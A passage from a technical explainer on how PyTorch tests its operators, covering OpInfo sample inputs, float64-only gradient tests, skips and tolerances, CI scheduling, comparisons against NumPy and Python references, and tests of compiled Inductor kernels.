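| 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 | 12 | 7 |

For the last shape, the seven sample inputs sum over:

- the default dimensions;
- the first dimension;
- the last dimension;
- the third dimension;
- all four dimensions;
- the first and last dimensions together;
- the second and fourth dimensions together.

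This is good coverage of the options. A developer who confused the first dimension with the last would almost certainly fail.

The longest sum in the set adds only 15 numbers, whereas a sum in a neural network can have thousands or millions of terms. Fifteen numbers are too few to be worth dividing among many groups of GPU threads, so these inputs are unlikely to reach the code that combines the groups' partial sums. Other operators have their own sample inputs, but these appear to be similarly small, since the file's standard dimensions are 3, 5, 10 and 20.

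PyTorch keeps sample inputs small because many tests use them and some of those tests are slow. Slow-mode gradcheck, for example, runs the function twice for every number in the input. PyTorch also repeats the tests across machines. According to a developer wiki page by PyTorch (2021), each pull request (a proposed code change) triggered 17 builds of about half an hour each, followed by about 11 full test runs of one and a half to two hours each.

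Reference inputs are much more demanding. For elementwise operators on two tensors, such as addition, *core.py* generates them automatically, with shapes ranging from empty tensors to a 1029 × 917 matrix. These shapes cover both the code that processes several numbers at once and the code that processes them one by one.

One set of inputs for real numbers consists of 256 pairs made from 16 chosen values, including zero, negative zero, ±0.001, ±π and numbers 0.00001 away from ±π. Other inputs contain very large or extreme values. PyTorch then generates the main set again with the numbers spaced out in memory because, as with matmul, the layout of the data can change which code runs.

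Addcmul takes three tensors, so it belongs to neither of the elementwise groups for which PyTorch generates reference inputs automatically. Its developer would have to write a function to generate them. If an entry has no such function, tests that would use reference inputs use the ordinary sample inputs instead.

Gradient tests use only the sample inputs. Addition also has a long list of reference inputs, including the large matrix and the carefully chosen values, but other tests use these to check the output, not the derivative.

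### From an entry to a named test

For each gradient test, a developer writes a single template. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the template for first derivatives is a function called test_fn_grad in a class called TestBwdGradients. A line above it, beginning with @ops, tells PyTorch to apply the template to everything in op_db. (The line also adds two smaller lists, for operators that take functions as arguments and for examples of user-defined operators.)

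Python doesn't run the template directly. When it imports the test file, a function called instantiate_device_type_tests creates a separate class for each device, and then works through the registry. The code that introduced @ops shows the steps:

1. Take the next OpInfo entry and look up its dtypes for the device, unless the template has its own list of dtypes.
2. Create one test for each dtype, with the device, dtype and operator filled in.
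3. Apply any decorators from the entry, such as an instruction to skip the test.

A later change, PyTorch's *Test parametrization for instantiated device-specific tests*, rebuilt @ops on a more general mechanism but left its behaviour almost the same. In PyTorch 2.6.0, a template can also narrow an entry's dtypes to those the template allows, as the gradient templates do.

The name of a generated test combines the names of the template, operator, device and dtype, in an order that PyTorch's *Running and writing tests* sets out. For torch.sum, the first-derivative template produces four tests on a CPU and an Nvidia GPU:

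- TestBwdGradientsCPU.test_fn_grad_sum_cpu_float64
- TestBwdGradientsCPU.test_fn_grad_sum_cpu_complex128
- TestBwdGradientsCUDA.test_fn_grad_sum_cuda_float64
- TestBwdGradientsCUDA.test_fn_grad_sum_cuda_complex128

Each of these named tests calls gradcheck many times, because it loops over the entry's sample inputs. None of the names appears in the source file. PyTorch warns new contributors that they may get the message "no tests collected" if they try to run the template by its original name.

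TestBwdGradients contains five templates. Two test the first and second derivatives of the ordinary function, and two do the same for its in-place form, which overwrites its input with the result. The fifth is the test that requires an error from operators without second derivatives. The number of generated tests is a poor measure of how much PyTorch has checked. For torch.sum, the five templates and two dtypes give ten named tests on each device, but only four compare derivatives. Of the other six, four skip themselves because torch.sum has no in-place form, and two because it has second derivatives.

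The original version of these tests also covered the method form of each operator, such as x.sum() in place of torch.sum(x). In PyTorch 2.6.0 those tests are commented out, with a note that they are slow and redundant. Both forms normally call the same operator, so they share its kernel and derivative formula, and testing the formula twice would add little. To catch errors in the small amount of code used only by the method form, the registry has a separate test that checks that the function, method and in-place forms perform the same operation.

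### Why the gradient tests use only float64

In PyTorch 2.6.0, all five templates allow only float64 and complex128, which stores a complex number as two float64 numbers, so none of the four test names for torch.sum ends in float32. The reason, according to a comment in the source code, is that "gradcheck requires double precision" (float64). In the same version, *test_ops_fwd_gradients.py* sets the same limit for forward mode.

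The generated gradient tests use float64 because finite differences in float32 are too inaccurate at gradcheck's default step, and the tests would reject correct formulas. Networks usually train in float32, float16 or bfloat16, and the generated tests don't check gradients in any of these types.

How much this matters depends on how PyTorch implements the derivative. PyTorch uses the same derivative formula for matrix multiplication in every dtype, so a float64 test gives good evidence that the formula is right for float32 training too. But float32 training does the multiplications in that formula with a float32 kernel, which the float64 test doesn't run. Tests of mm's float32 output can cover that kernel, because the forward and backward passes both call mm.

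Some operators have a dedicated backward kernel that computes the whole derivative. Forward tests would not run this kernel, and it may contain separate code for each dtype. If the float32 code returned gradients 1 per cent too small, the float64 gradient tests and the tests of the float32 output would all still pass.

The registry generates some tests that involve derivatives in lower precision. The dtype test requires backward passes to run in the dtypes the entry lists for them, but it doesn't check the numbers they produce. An older copy of PyTorch's *test ops* compares an operator's different forms only in float32 and complex64, to save time. The forms normally share kernels, so a kernel error would affect them all equally. Developers also write tests by hand for particular operators, and some of those may compare low-precision gradients directly.

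A more direct check would compare the gradients computed in float32 and float64 at the same inputs. It doesn't divide by a tiny step, so float32 rounding error would stay small. For a gradient near 1, PyTorch's default float32 tolerance allows an error of about 0.00001, and a 1 per cent error would be almost a thousand times larger. In bfloat16, the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 is 0.8 per cent, so a test in that format would have to average the errors over many entries to distinguish a steady 1 per cent error from ordinary rounding.

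Developers outside PyTorch run into the same limit. In the forum thread *How to Compare Custom CUDA Gradients with PyTorch's Autograd Gradients?*, a user had written forward and backward kernels that accepted only float32, so they could not test them with gradcheck's defaults, which require float64.

The gradient tests are broader than a plain call to gradcheck in two other ways. They compare batched and separate backward passes unless an entry turns this off, whereas gradcheck skips the comparison by default. They can also test an operator's forward mode even if the operator has no backward mode, a change made in PyTorch's *Decouple forward AD checks from backward AD in OpInfo tests and gradcheck*.

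### Skips, expected failures and looser tolerances

If an operator fails a generated test for a good reason, such as a known limitation of one device, the developer can attach an instruction to the operator's entry. Each instruction can specify a test class, a test name, a device and a list of dtypes, and it applies to every test that matches all the details given. An instruction to skip test_fn_grad for torch.sum on CUDA in complex128 would remove one test. The same instruction without a device or dtype would remove all four.

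Python never runs a skipped test, but it does run a test marked as an expected failure and reports a problem if the test passes. An expected failure is better for a known bug, because the developers find out when someone fixes it. PyTorch 2.6.0 marks the first-derivative template as an expected failure for every operator on s390x, IBM's mainframe processors.

But a test marked as an expected failure can fail for almost any reason and still be accepted. If an operator's gradient is already wrong in such a test, a second error in the same gradient will normally leave the test failing as before. With either kind of instruction, the test normally won't detect a new error in the calculation.

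Tolerance overrides use the same mechanism. They allow larger differences between results for particular dtypes or devices, usually because correct kernels there differ by more than the default tolerance. For gradient tests, an entry can also select fast or slow mode and set how much the results of two identical backward passes may differ.

The dtype list has its own tests, but no generated test can check whether a skip or a looser tolerance is still justified, so people have to. A reviewer can ask the reason for a new skip in a proposed code change, and anyone can remove an old skip and rerun the test. Unusually broad skips deserve particular attention because they may cover dtypes and devices that never had the original problem.

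### When the tests run

PyTorch's CI divides its jobs into groups called workflows and runs them at different times. PyTorch's *Continuous Integration* gives this arrangement:

| Workflow | When it runs |
|---|---|
| pull, lint | On every pull request and every commit to main, PyTorch's development branch |
| trunk, inductor | On every commit to main |
| periodic, slow | On a schedule |

A developer can start the later workflows earlier by attaching a label to a pull request. The trunk jobs run after the merge because they usually need more computing resources, according to the notes that accompany PyTorch 1.13.1. In that version, the periodic jobs ran every few hours.

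The division has changed over time. PyTorch's *Move pull and trunk slow tests to periodic* proposed moving slow tests for CPUs and one type of Nvidia GPU to the periodic workflow, because the slow jobs took 1.5 to 2 times as long as other jobs. It also cited correlations of 0.98 and 0.93 between the slow jobs and the corresponding default jobs, presumably in whether they passed.

High correlations between the two jobs' results are a reasonable argument for saving time, but they are weak evidence about rare bugs. Both jobs fail on a commit that breaks the build and pass on a good one. A numerical error that only a slow test could detect might occur once in thousands of commits, which would barely change the correlation.

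Slow-mode gradcheck is also off by default. PyTorch's tests use it only when someone turns on the PYTORCH_TEST_WITH_SLOW_GRADCHECK setting or an operator's entry specifies it. The developer wiki describes slow mode as more accurate. An older version of PyTorch's *generate ci workflows* had a separate label, ciflow/slow-gradcheck, for these jobs. The tests on an ordinary pull request therefore share fast mode's weakness in detecting isolated errors in a large Jacobian.

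CI can also run only some of the tests. The test runner, run_test.py, has a feature called target determination, which selects tests based on the files a change touches. One rule in PyTorch's selection code uses the tests that have already failed in the same pull request. Both are sensible ways to find ordinary mistakes quickly, but they work less well when a change affects an operator through a seemingly unrelated file. Only a full run is then sure to include the relevant test.

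After a merge, PyTorch tracks stable commits with a branch called viable/strict, which advances to a newer commit on main only if a chosen set of tests passes. These tests come from the trunk, pull, lint and documentation jobs, according to PyTorch's *viable/strict CI Jobs* (2026). The set excludes the periodic and slow workflows, so a commit could reach viable/strict before its slow tests had finished.

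### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. If CI blocked pull requests whenever a flaky test failed, developers would waste time on problems they hadn't caused, so PyTorch has several ways to set these tests aside.

PyTorch keeps the code that tracks disabled and slow tests in a separate repository, test-infra. PyTorch can also disable a whole CI job. PyTorch's *Apply filter logic to disabled jobs dynamically* made CI compare workflow and platform names with a published list and skip any job that matched. In the change's example, a GitHub issue disabled one group of compiler tests on one Linux platform. Because the list is separate from the tests, a reviewer who reads only the test files won't see that a job has stopped running.

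A milder option is the "unstable" workflow, where PyTorch puts experimental and flaky jobs. These jobs still run on every commit, but a failure doesn't block a merge. Failures are still recorded, but they are useful only if someone looks at them.

A test that compares numbers can be flaky because ordinary rounding errors come close to its tolerance and sometimes exceed it. The same narrow margin makes it sensitive to small errors in a kernel, so the tests that developers have most reason to disable may include some of the strictest. Before disabling one, a developer could record the size of the error over many runs and compare the typical error between PyTorch versions. A shift would suggest a numerical change rather than ordinary flakiness.

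## What operator outputs are compared with, and how closely

Gradcheck can pass when an operator computes the wrong function, as long as the derivative formula matches that function. To catch this mistake, a test has to compare the output with a value obtained another way. PyTorch gets this value from NumPy, a second version written in Python, or the same operator run on another device or called differently.

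Most of the general tests are in test_ops.py. The first four rows of this table describe that file in PyTorch 2.6.0, and the last two describe the copy of PyTorch in Android's source repository.

| Test | Compared with | dtypes | Devices | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_numpy_ref | The NumPy function in the operator's entry | float64, int64, complex128 | Native, but not CPU | Default |
| test_compare_cpu | The same operator on a CPU | One that both devices support | CUDA | atol and rtol both 0.001 |
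| test_python_ref | A second version written in Python | All that the entry lists | Native | Default, with a fallback |
| test_noncontiguous_samples | The same operator on data stored without gaps | float32, int64, complex64 | Native | Default |
| test_variant_consistency_eager | The operator's function form | float32, complex64 | All | Default |
| test_out | An ordinary call to the same operator | One | All | Default |

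"Native" devices are those that PyTorch supports directly, such as CPU and CUDA. These tests also run on Intel's Gaudi accelerators. An operator's entry can override the default tolerance. The first three tests use the larger set of reference inputs if the entry has one, and the last three use the ordinary sample inputs.

### Default tolerances by dtype

When a test doesn't set a tolerance, PyTorch's comparison functions choose one by dtype:

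| dtype | rtol | atol | Allowed error at 1 | The same error in gaps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000002 | 900 million |
| float32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000113 | 95 |
| float16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00101 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01601 | 2 |

Complex numbers get the tolerance of the format that stores their two parts, and integers have to match exactly.

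The float64 tolerance is very loose for such a precise format. Rounding a number to float32 changes it by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and the float64 rtol allows 10. A float64 kernel that rounded all its results to float32 would therefore pass, provided they were within float32's range. Gradcheck would usually reject the same kernel, because it divides by a tiny step, which magnifies the rounding error.

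Near 1, the float16 tolerance is only about one gap between adjacent representable values, which leaves little room for a correct kernel that rounds several times. The bfloat16 tolerance is small compared with the gaps but large as a percentage. If every bfloat16 result were 1 per cent too small, they would all still pass, even with ordinary rounding added, because the tests compare each entry separately instead of averaging the errors.

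### NumPy as the reference

test_numpy_ref converts the input tensors to NumPy arrays, passes them to the function in the entry's ref field, and compares the result with the operator's output. PyTorch's *[Testing] Adding reference tests to `OpInfo` class* extended reference tests beyond elementwise functions. test_numpy_ref leaves out reductions, Fourier transforms, and elementwise operators on one or two tensors, all of which have separate test files.

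The test against NumPy uses float64 and complex128 for non-integer inputs. According to a comment in the code, NumPy does many calculations internally in double precision, so comparisons in other formats could fail even when PyTorch is right. The test checks that an operator computes the intended function, but it doesn't run the float32 kernel that most programs use.

NumPy is a good reference because different people wrote it and most of its code is separate from PyTorch's, but it can still be wrong. For example, one PyTorch code change is titled *Fix failing test due to a bug in NumPy when using OpenBLAS* (OpenBLAS is a library of matrix routines).

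The expected values can also change between NumPy versions. PyTorch issue 125198 describes a test that passed with NumPy 1.24.4 but failed with 1.25.0 on several generations of Nvidia GPU. The reporter didn't know why PyTorch's CI hadn't shown the failure. A failed comparison shows only that the two results differ, so a developer has to find out which one is wrong.

### A condition that skips every CPU run

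In PyTorch 2.6.0, test_numpy_ref begins with a condition for skipping the test. In outline, it reads:

compiler run **and** one of two window functions **and** float64 **and** CUDA **or** CPU

The two window functions, exponential and Bartlett, produce curves that taper a signal. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so it groups the condition like this:

(compiler run **and** one of two window functions **and** float64 **and** CUDA) **or** CPU

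On a CPU, the part after "or" is always true, so the test skips every operator, whether or not the compiler is in use.

This looks like a mistake. Parentheses around "CUDA or CPU" would have limited the skip to two functions in compiler runs. The comment above the test gives the purpose as "skip windows case on CPU" and cites GitHub issue 129947. "Windows" could mean the window functions or Microsoft's operating system, but neither meaning would require skipping every operator.

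The test lacks the skip in PyTorch 1.13.1 but has it in 2.6.0. GitHub numbers issues in order, and issue 125198, the report about NumPy 1.25, mentions a build from 29 April 2024. The comment must have been written after that report, and the "or CPU" part was probably added at the same time as the comment.

Only operators that would otherwise run this test on a CPU lose coverage. The separate elementwise, reduction and Fourier tests don't use this condition. The CUDA version of test_numpy_ref also still runs, and it can catch a mistake in a composite operator because such an operator calls the same sequence of operators on both devices.

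A mistake in a kernel used only on CPUs is easier to miss. The CPU–CUDA comparison leaves out any operator that has a NumPy reference because, according to a comment, PyTorch doesn't need to compare the two devices with each other if it compares both with NumPy. But if the NumPy comparison skips the CPU, neither test compares the operator's CPU output with anything. Some of these operators have a Python reference or hand-written tests, which could still expose the mistake.

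A skipped test doesn't make a CI job fail, so an accidental skip can go unnoticed. PyTorch could catch such skips by counting how many tests from each template run on each device. Here the count for test_numpy_ref on CPUs would have fallen to zero.

### Comparing CUDA with the CPU

test_compare_cpu creates inputs on an Nvidia GPU, copies them to the CPU, runs the operator on both and compares the outputs. It covers operators and Python references that have no NumPy reference. It tests each operator in one dtype, normally float32, chosen from those that both devices support. It would therefore usually miss an error in the operator's float16 or bfloat16 CUDA kernel.

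Both tolerances are 0.001, much looser than the float32 defaults:

| CPU result | Allowed difference | Relative to the CPU result | Difference allowed by the float32 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.000011 |
| 0.001 | 0.001001 | 100.1% | 0.00001 |

A CUDA kernel that made every result 0.1 per cent too large would pass, however large or small the results were. If the correct results were all 0.001 or less, a kernel that returned only zeros would also pass. This could matter for an operator that returns probabilities spread over thousands of categories.

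The developers say the tolerance is loose because the test runs with the slow tests and they "don't want the periodic tests to fail frequently". That doesn't show that correct kernels need a tolerance this loose. The test uses one pair of tolerances for every operator, so the pair has to allow for the operators with the largest legitimate differences. Recording the usual difference for each operator would let PyTorch's developers set tighter limits for most of them.

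Some operators have more than one correct answer. For example, a singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into three factors, and reversing the signs of matching vectors in two of them leaves the product of all three unchanged, so the CPU and GPU can return different signs. Before comparing the results, the test applies the same output function that gradcheck uses, which can remove this ambiguity.

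That function can also remove information that the test should compare. For linalg.slogdet, it keeps only the logarithm. If the same inputs reach the CPU–CUDA comparison, the test doesn't check the determinant's sign, which should be the same on both devices. A separate output function for this test would avoid the problem.

Under the rule about NumPy references, adding a reference to an operator can replace a loose test of its float32 kernel with a strict test of its float64 kernel. The operator gets a float64 comparison on CUDA, but not the float32 comparison with the CPU that operators without a reference normally get. Running both comparisons would cover more code.

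### Python references and their fallback

PyTorch has second versions of many operators, written in Python from simpler operations and labeled "experimental Python references" in the test file. test_python_ref runs the reference and the ordinary operator on the same inputs and compares the results, including shapes and dtypes. When a reference calls another torch function, the test redirects the call to that function's Python reference.

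A second test, test_python_ref_torch_fallback, leaves those inner calls alone, so they run PyTorch's ordinary operators. A third, for CUDA only, records the reference's operations and then runs them through PyTorch's built-in kernels. All three use the same rule when the results disagree:

1. If the inputs are integers, float64 or complex128, the test fails.
2. Otherwise, PyTorch converts the inputs to float64 or complex128 and runs the ordinary operator again.
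3. It adds up the absolute differences between the reference's output and this more precise result, and does the same for the operator's original output.
4. The test passes with a warning if the reference's total is no larger than the operator's. If it is larger, the test fails.

Suppose the correct results are 1, 2 and 3. The reference returns them, but the operator's float32 kernel returns 0.99, 1.98 and 2.97. Because the two don't match, PyTorch runs the operator in float64, which gives 1, 2 and 3. Against these values, the reference's total error is 0 and the operator's is 0.06, so the test passes with a warning, even though the operator's float32 results are 1 per cent too low.

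The outcome depends on which calculations contain the error:

| Where the error is | float64 test | float32 test |
|---|---|---|
| The reference, in both dtypes | Fails | Fails |
| The operator's float32 kernel only | Passes | Passes with a warning |
| The operator's float64 kernel only | Fails | Passes |
| The operator, in both dtypes | Fails | Fails |
| The operator and reference, with the same error in both dtypes | Passes | Passes |

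The fourth row fails in float32 because the operator itself also produces the more precise result, with the same error. This makes the operator appear accurate and the correct reference appear wrong. The failure is useful, but its message attributes the error to the reference.

This fallback makes sense for checking that a reference is at least as accurate as the operator it stands in for. It prevents a reference from failing just because it rounds less. But it gives little protection against an error that affects only the operator's float32, float16 or bfloat16 kernel. A simple improvement would be to also limit the operator's distance from the float64 result.

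The test handles infinity and NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result) differently. If the operator returns infinity where a finite number belongs, its total error is infinite, so an accurate reference passes. If it returns NaN there, its total error is NaN, and the test fails because no number is less than or equal to NaN.

The rule also becomes stricter after the first disagreement, because the code never clears its record of it. Every later input then goes through the distance comparison, even if its two results are within tolerance. That comparison has no tolerance of its own, so a reference could fail because of a tiny extra rounding error on a later input, and changing the order of the inputs could change the test result.

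Some of the groups that supply operators to tests, such as those for reductions, also leave out the Python references. In the developer forum thread *Addressing Test hole for PrimTorch decomposition operators*, a contributor described finding this while fixing an operator that behaved differently in compiled programs. When the contributor added the references to one of these tests, some cases failed. The contributor wasn't sure whether the references had been left out intentionally.

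### The same operator called another way

test_noncontiguous_samples compares each operator's results on ordinary tensors with its results on tensors that hold the same values spaced out in memory. This can expose a kernel that reads the wrong memory locations when there are gaps. PyTorch 2.6.0 turns off TF32 for the test, presumably because the format's lower precision could make correct results differ by more than the float32 tolerance.

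The test also compares float32 gradients between the two layouts, using the same random incoming gradient for both. This supplements the float64 gradient tests, but an error that affected both layouts equally would still pass.

test_variant_consistency_eager uses an operator's function form, such as torch.sum(x), as the reference and compares it with the method form, the in-place form, symbols such as + and any alternative names. It compares gradients only for the operator's first input, and only if the operator returns a single tensor. Catching an error in the derivative with respect to a second input would require another test.

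Many operators accept an argument called `out`, a tensor for storing the result. In `test_out`, PyTorch fills this tensor with NaN, or with the largest possible value if it is an integer tensor, before calling the operator. A kernel that mistakenly added its result to the old contents would then give a clearly wrong answer. The test also uses output tensors that have gaps in memory or start empty.

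PyTorch normally stores true as 1, but another test replaces it in the inputs with random larger numbers and requires the same result. This can catch a kernel that works only if true is stored as 1.

These tests are good at finding errors that depend on memory layout, the form of the call or old data, but they can't show that the ordinary result is correct. If torch.sum always left out the last number, its function and method forms would still return the same result.

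### Elementwise functions, reductions and Fourier transforms

PyTorch's *test unary ufuncs* covers elementwise functions of one tensor, such as sine and square root. If an operator has a reference in NumPy or SciPy, a library of scientific functions, PyTorch compares their outputs on ordinary, small and large values. Large values are particularly useful for testing sine because a kernel normally starts by subtracting a multiple of π from the input, and a small error in that step can change the result completely.

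The reference test in PyTorch's *test binary ufuncs* does the same for elementwise functions of two tensors, such as addition. NumPy has no bfloat16 format, so the test has a separate path for comparing bfloat16 outputs with NumPy's float32 values. These elementwise tests are much better evidence about low-precision kernels than test_numpy_ref, because they include formats other than float64.

PyTorch also tests reductions against NumPy, but a passing test did not always show that the results agreed. For uint8, which stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, NumPy and PyTorch return the result of one reduction in different integer formats, and the older test passed when the comparison ended in a type error. The code change *Improve uint{16,32,64} dlpack/numpy compatibility* removed that expectation and let the test compare values without requiring the formats to match.

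The same test contains the note "TODO: Investigate why the output is not close to numpy." The cause might be harmless, such as a different order of addition. But until someone finds it, developers can't tell how much of the difference would remain if the code were correct, which makes it hard to choose a sensible tolerance.

PyTorch's test file *test spectral ops* compares Fourier transforms with NumPy's. A Fourier transform describes a signal as a combination of frequencies, and the inverse transform recovers the signal. Another test in the file applies a transform and then its inverse, and checks that the original values come back. It includes float16 and its complex equivalent, with absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol) of 0.01.

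The round trip doesn't need a second implementation, but errors in the two transforms can cancel. If the forward transform doubled every value and the inverse halved it, the round trip would still return the original signal. Comparing the forward transform with NumPy would expose the error.

### Coverage of float16 and bfloat16

Low-precision outputs matter because large networks spend much of their time multiplying float16 or bfloat16 matrices. The dtype test described earlier checks whether an operator accepts these formats, but not what it returns. The tests in this section vary in how well they cover the values:

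| Test | float16 and bfloat16 coverage |
|---|---|
| test_numpy_ref | None |
| test_noncontiguous_samples, test_variant_consistency_eager | None |
| test_compare_cpu, test_out | Rare, because they normally choose float32 |
| test_python_ref | Both formats, but an error only in the operator's kernel usually gives a warning |
| Elementwise tests | Both formats, for operators with a reference |
| Fourier round trip | float16 only, with a tolerance of 0.01 |

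Coverage is best for elementwise functions. For other operators, there may be no general test that strictly compares the ordinary output of a float16 or bfloat16 kernel with an independent result. Developers also write tests for particular operators, including matrix multiplication, so the gap is smaller for important operators than the table alone suggests. But they have to choose sizes, layouts and tolerances for each of those tests, and a new kernel doesn't get them automatically from its OpInfo entry.

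A test in test_ops.py is a useful model for a more general check. It runs an operator in complex32, which stores a complex number as two float16 numbers, and again in complex64. It rounds the complex64 result to complex32 before comparing the two, because values that fit in complex64 can overflow in complex32.

The same approach could compare float16 and bfloat16 outputs with float32 ones. It would catch large errors confined to a low-precision kernel, and unlike test_python_ref, it would fail when the operator was the inaccurate one. It would not catch an error that the operator also made in float32. For matrix products, it would also need inputs that produce longer sums than the usual samples do.

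### Apple's GPUs

PyTorch calls Apple's GPUs MPS, after Apple's Metal Performance Shaders library. MPS doesn't support float64, so the usual gradient tests and the float64 version of test_numpy_ref can't run there.

PyTorch's *Slowly introduce ops to be tested by test_numpy_ref on MPS backend* introduced a float32 version of the NumPy test for MPS, one group of operators at a time. According to the change's description, the test would have caught an existing bug. Before the fix, the test failed for torch.where, which chooses each value from one of two tensors according to a condition.

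Introducing operators gradually lets developers turn on the tests that already pass without fixing every failure first, but the test doesn't cover operators that aren't yet on the list. PyTorch also has tests that compare MPS outputs with CPU outputs, with lists of the operators and dtypes expected to fail. The size of those lists matters as much as the number of passing tests, because a test that is already expected to fail rarely exposes a new error.

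Comparing MPS outputs with CPU outputs can expose mistakes in Apple's kernels or in PyTorch's calls to them. This check is weaker for composite operators, because both devices may run the same sequence of simpler operations. NumPy provides a more independent check for these operators, even in float32.

### Why two wrong results can agree

Let t be the correct result, and suppose two implementations return t + e₁ and t + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors. A comparison measures

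(t + e₁) − (t + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

Comparing the outputs of two implementations doesn't detect errors that both share. If both return 1.05 when the correct answer is 1, their difference is zero, so the comparison passes at any tolerance.

A comparison can miss an error when both sides call the same code. If a Python reference for softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities, uses the same exponential kernel as the ordinary operator, an error in that kernel can affect both results. Similarly, NumPy and PyTorch can both use Intel's MKL for matrix products on a CPU, so comparing their results could miss a bug in MKL.

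It can also happen when the code is separate but based on the same misunderstanding. In the earlier variance example, a developer divided by n instead of n − 1, and gradcheck passed. A comparison with NumPy could pass too, because NumPy's variance function divides by n by default. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, both libraries would return 0.67 instead of the intended 1.

Working out that example by hand would expose the mistake, and so would checking a known property. Over many random samples, variances calculated by dividing by n − 1 should average out to the true variance, while dividing by n gives an average that is too small. These checks don't require another full implementation, although someone still has to choose the right property.

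The registry that supplies the test inputs also contains the ref field, so one code change can alter an operator, its reference and the inputs used to compare them. This is often necessary when PyTorch deliberately changes what an operator does. A reviewer can run the new operator against the old reference and ask for a reason for every difference before accepting the new expected values.

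## Tests of compiled and distributed code

Most of the generated tests described so far run in a single process and in eager mode, where PyTorch runs each operator as soon as Python calls it, using a kernel written in advance. Large training jobs often use torch.compile, which generates new kernels for the program, and divide the work among several processes, usually one per GPU, that exchange results. An ordinary eager-mode test runs neither the generated kernels nor the code that combines results across processes.

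### How a compiled operator differs

torch.compile records the operators that a Python function calls and passes the recorded sequence to TorchInductor, or Inductor for short, which generates the kernels. For Nvidia GPUs, Inductor mostly writes them in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. For CPUs, it writes C++.

The compiler first breaks many operators into simpler ones. The Python references also reduce to a small set of "primitive" operations, according to PyTorch's *refs.py*. A compiled softmax may therefore consist of a maximum, a subtraction, an exponential, a sum and a division, while eager mode calls a single softmax kernel. Because the two calculations use largely separate code, comparing them can reveal an error in either one. Developers learn less from comparing matrix multiplications, because Inductor by default usually calls the same library as eager mode.

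The main generated test of compiled operators is in PyTorch's *test_torchinductor_opinfo.py*. In PyTorch 2.6.0, this file has one template, test_comprehensive, which runs over op_db, as the templates in test_ops.py do. For each sample input, it runs the operator with and without compilation and compares the results. It covers CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Intel GPUs.

The template tests float16, float32, float64, two integer formats and booleans. It also tests 8-bit integers for four operators that resize images. It doesn't test bfloat16, as a comment in the file notes, so only another test could catch a mistake in how Inductor handles that format.

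The tests run most operators on all their ordinary sample inputs, but they run a long list of operators on only the first sample in certain dtypes. On Nvidia GPUs, the list includes the float16 versions of multiplication, division, variance, two-dimensional convolution and addcmul. If addcmul's first sample leaves the optional factor `value` at 1, the float16 test would accept a compiled kernel that ignored `value`. Developers can run every sample by turning on the `PYTORCH_ALL_SAMPLES` setting.

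Inductor can normally fall back on the eager kernel when it has no compiled version of an operator. The test turns off the automatic form of this fallback, which could otherwise lead it to compare an eager kernel with itself.

Second, the compiler may have to stop at an operator whose output size depends on the data, such as one that returns the positions of all non-zero entries, and let Python run it in eager mode. This is called a graph break. PyTorch's *Allow graph breaks in inductor opinfo tests* made the test accept these breaks because the expected failures were hiding real numerical errors. These operators may therefore pass the test while running little or no compiled code.

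### Tolerances, gradients and random numbers

For float32, test_comprehensive normally uses an rtol of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times PyTorch's usual value, and an atol of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Many operators have their own settings, including these:

| Operator | dtype and device | atol | rtol |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | float16, CPU and CUDA | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| normalize, which scales a vector to length one | float16, CUDA | 0.001 | 0.05 |
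| Bicubic image resizing | float32, CPU | 0.005 | 0 |
| Bilinear image resizing | 8-bit integers, CPU | 1 | 0 |

With the softmax setting, a compiled kernel could pass even if every probability it returned was 2 per cent too small. The probabilities would add up to 0.98 instead of 1. Checking their sum would expose the error, because ordinary float16 rounding would change the sum of a few probabilities by much less than 0.02.

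Compiled results sometimes differ from eager results because they are more accurate. In float16, eager mode calculates (2048 + 1) − 2048 as 0, since 2049 rounds to 2048. A compiled kernel may keep the intermediate value in float32 and return 1. For several float16 operators on GPUs, the test therefore calculates the expected result in float32. This allows a correct kernel to pass without a looser tolerance, which would also let larger errors through.

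On GPUs, the test also compares gradients wherever an operator supports them. This partly fills the gap left by the float64-only gradient tests. If a dedicated float32 backward kernel returned gradients 1 per cent too small and Inductor generated its own code for the calculation, the two results would disagree and the test would fail. A wrong derivative formula would usually still pass, because the compiler builds its backward pass by recording the operations that autograd's formulas call.

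The CPU version doesn't compare gradients. Developers wrote in a comment that they were skipping the check "for now". On GPUs, they also turned off the gradient comparison for some forms of index_reduce, which combines selected entries of a tensor. For one form, they cited an "unreasonably high atol requirement" in a comment.

The test doesn't compare the output values of random operators, since compiled and eager code can draw different random numbers. Dropout, for example, sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. A compiled version that left out the division would pass the output comparison. Averaging many outputs would reveal the error. With p = 0.5, inputs of 1 would give an average near 0.5 instead of 1.

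The file also has its own skips and expected failures. For CPUs, it lists 20 operators or variants that are expected to fail in at least one dtype, including three forms of normal, which draws random numbers. On Nvidia GPUs, it skips three batch normalization operators because their tests are flaky. Batch normalization rescales data inside many image networks, and the test still covers a more commonly used form.

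### Why fused kernels need their own tests

Compilation saves time largely by fusing operators. For example, eager mode computes y = relu(a × b + c), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, by running three kernels. The first two write their results to memory for the next one to read. Inductor can generate a single kernel that reads a, b and c once, does all three steps and writes only y.

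Single-operator tests make Inductor generate separate kernels for multiplication, addition and relu, but never a fused kernel that combines them. All three tests can pass while the fused kernel is wrong, because fusion adds decisions about which steps to combine, where to read each value and when to overwrite memory.

For example, suppose a program doubles the vector (1, 2, 3) in place and then reverses it. The correct answer is (6, 4, 2). The result's first entry depends on the last entry of the doubled vector, which a different GPU thread may calculate. If the compiler combined the steps without allowing for this, the thread producing the first entry could read the old value, 3, and the program could return (3, 4, 2). Separate tests of doubling and reversing would both pass.

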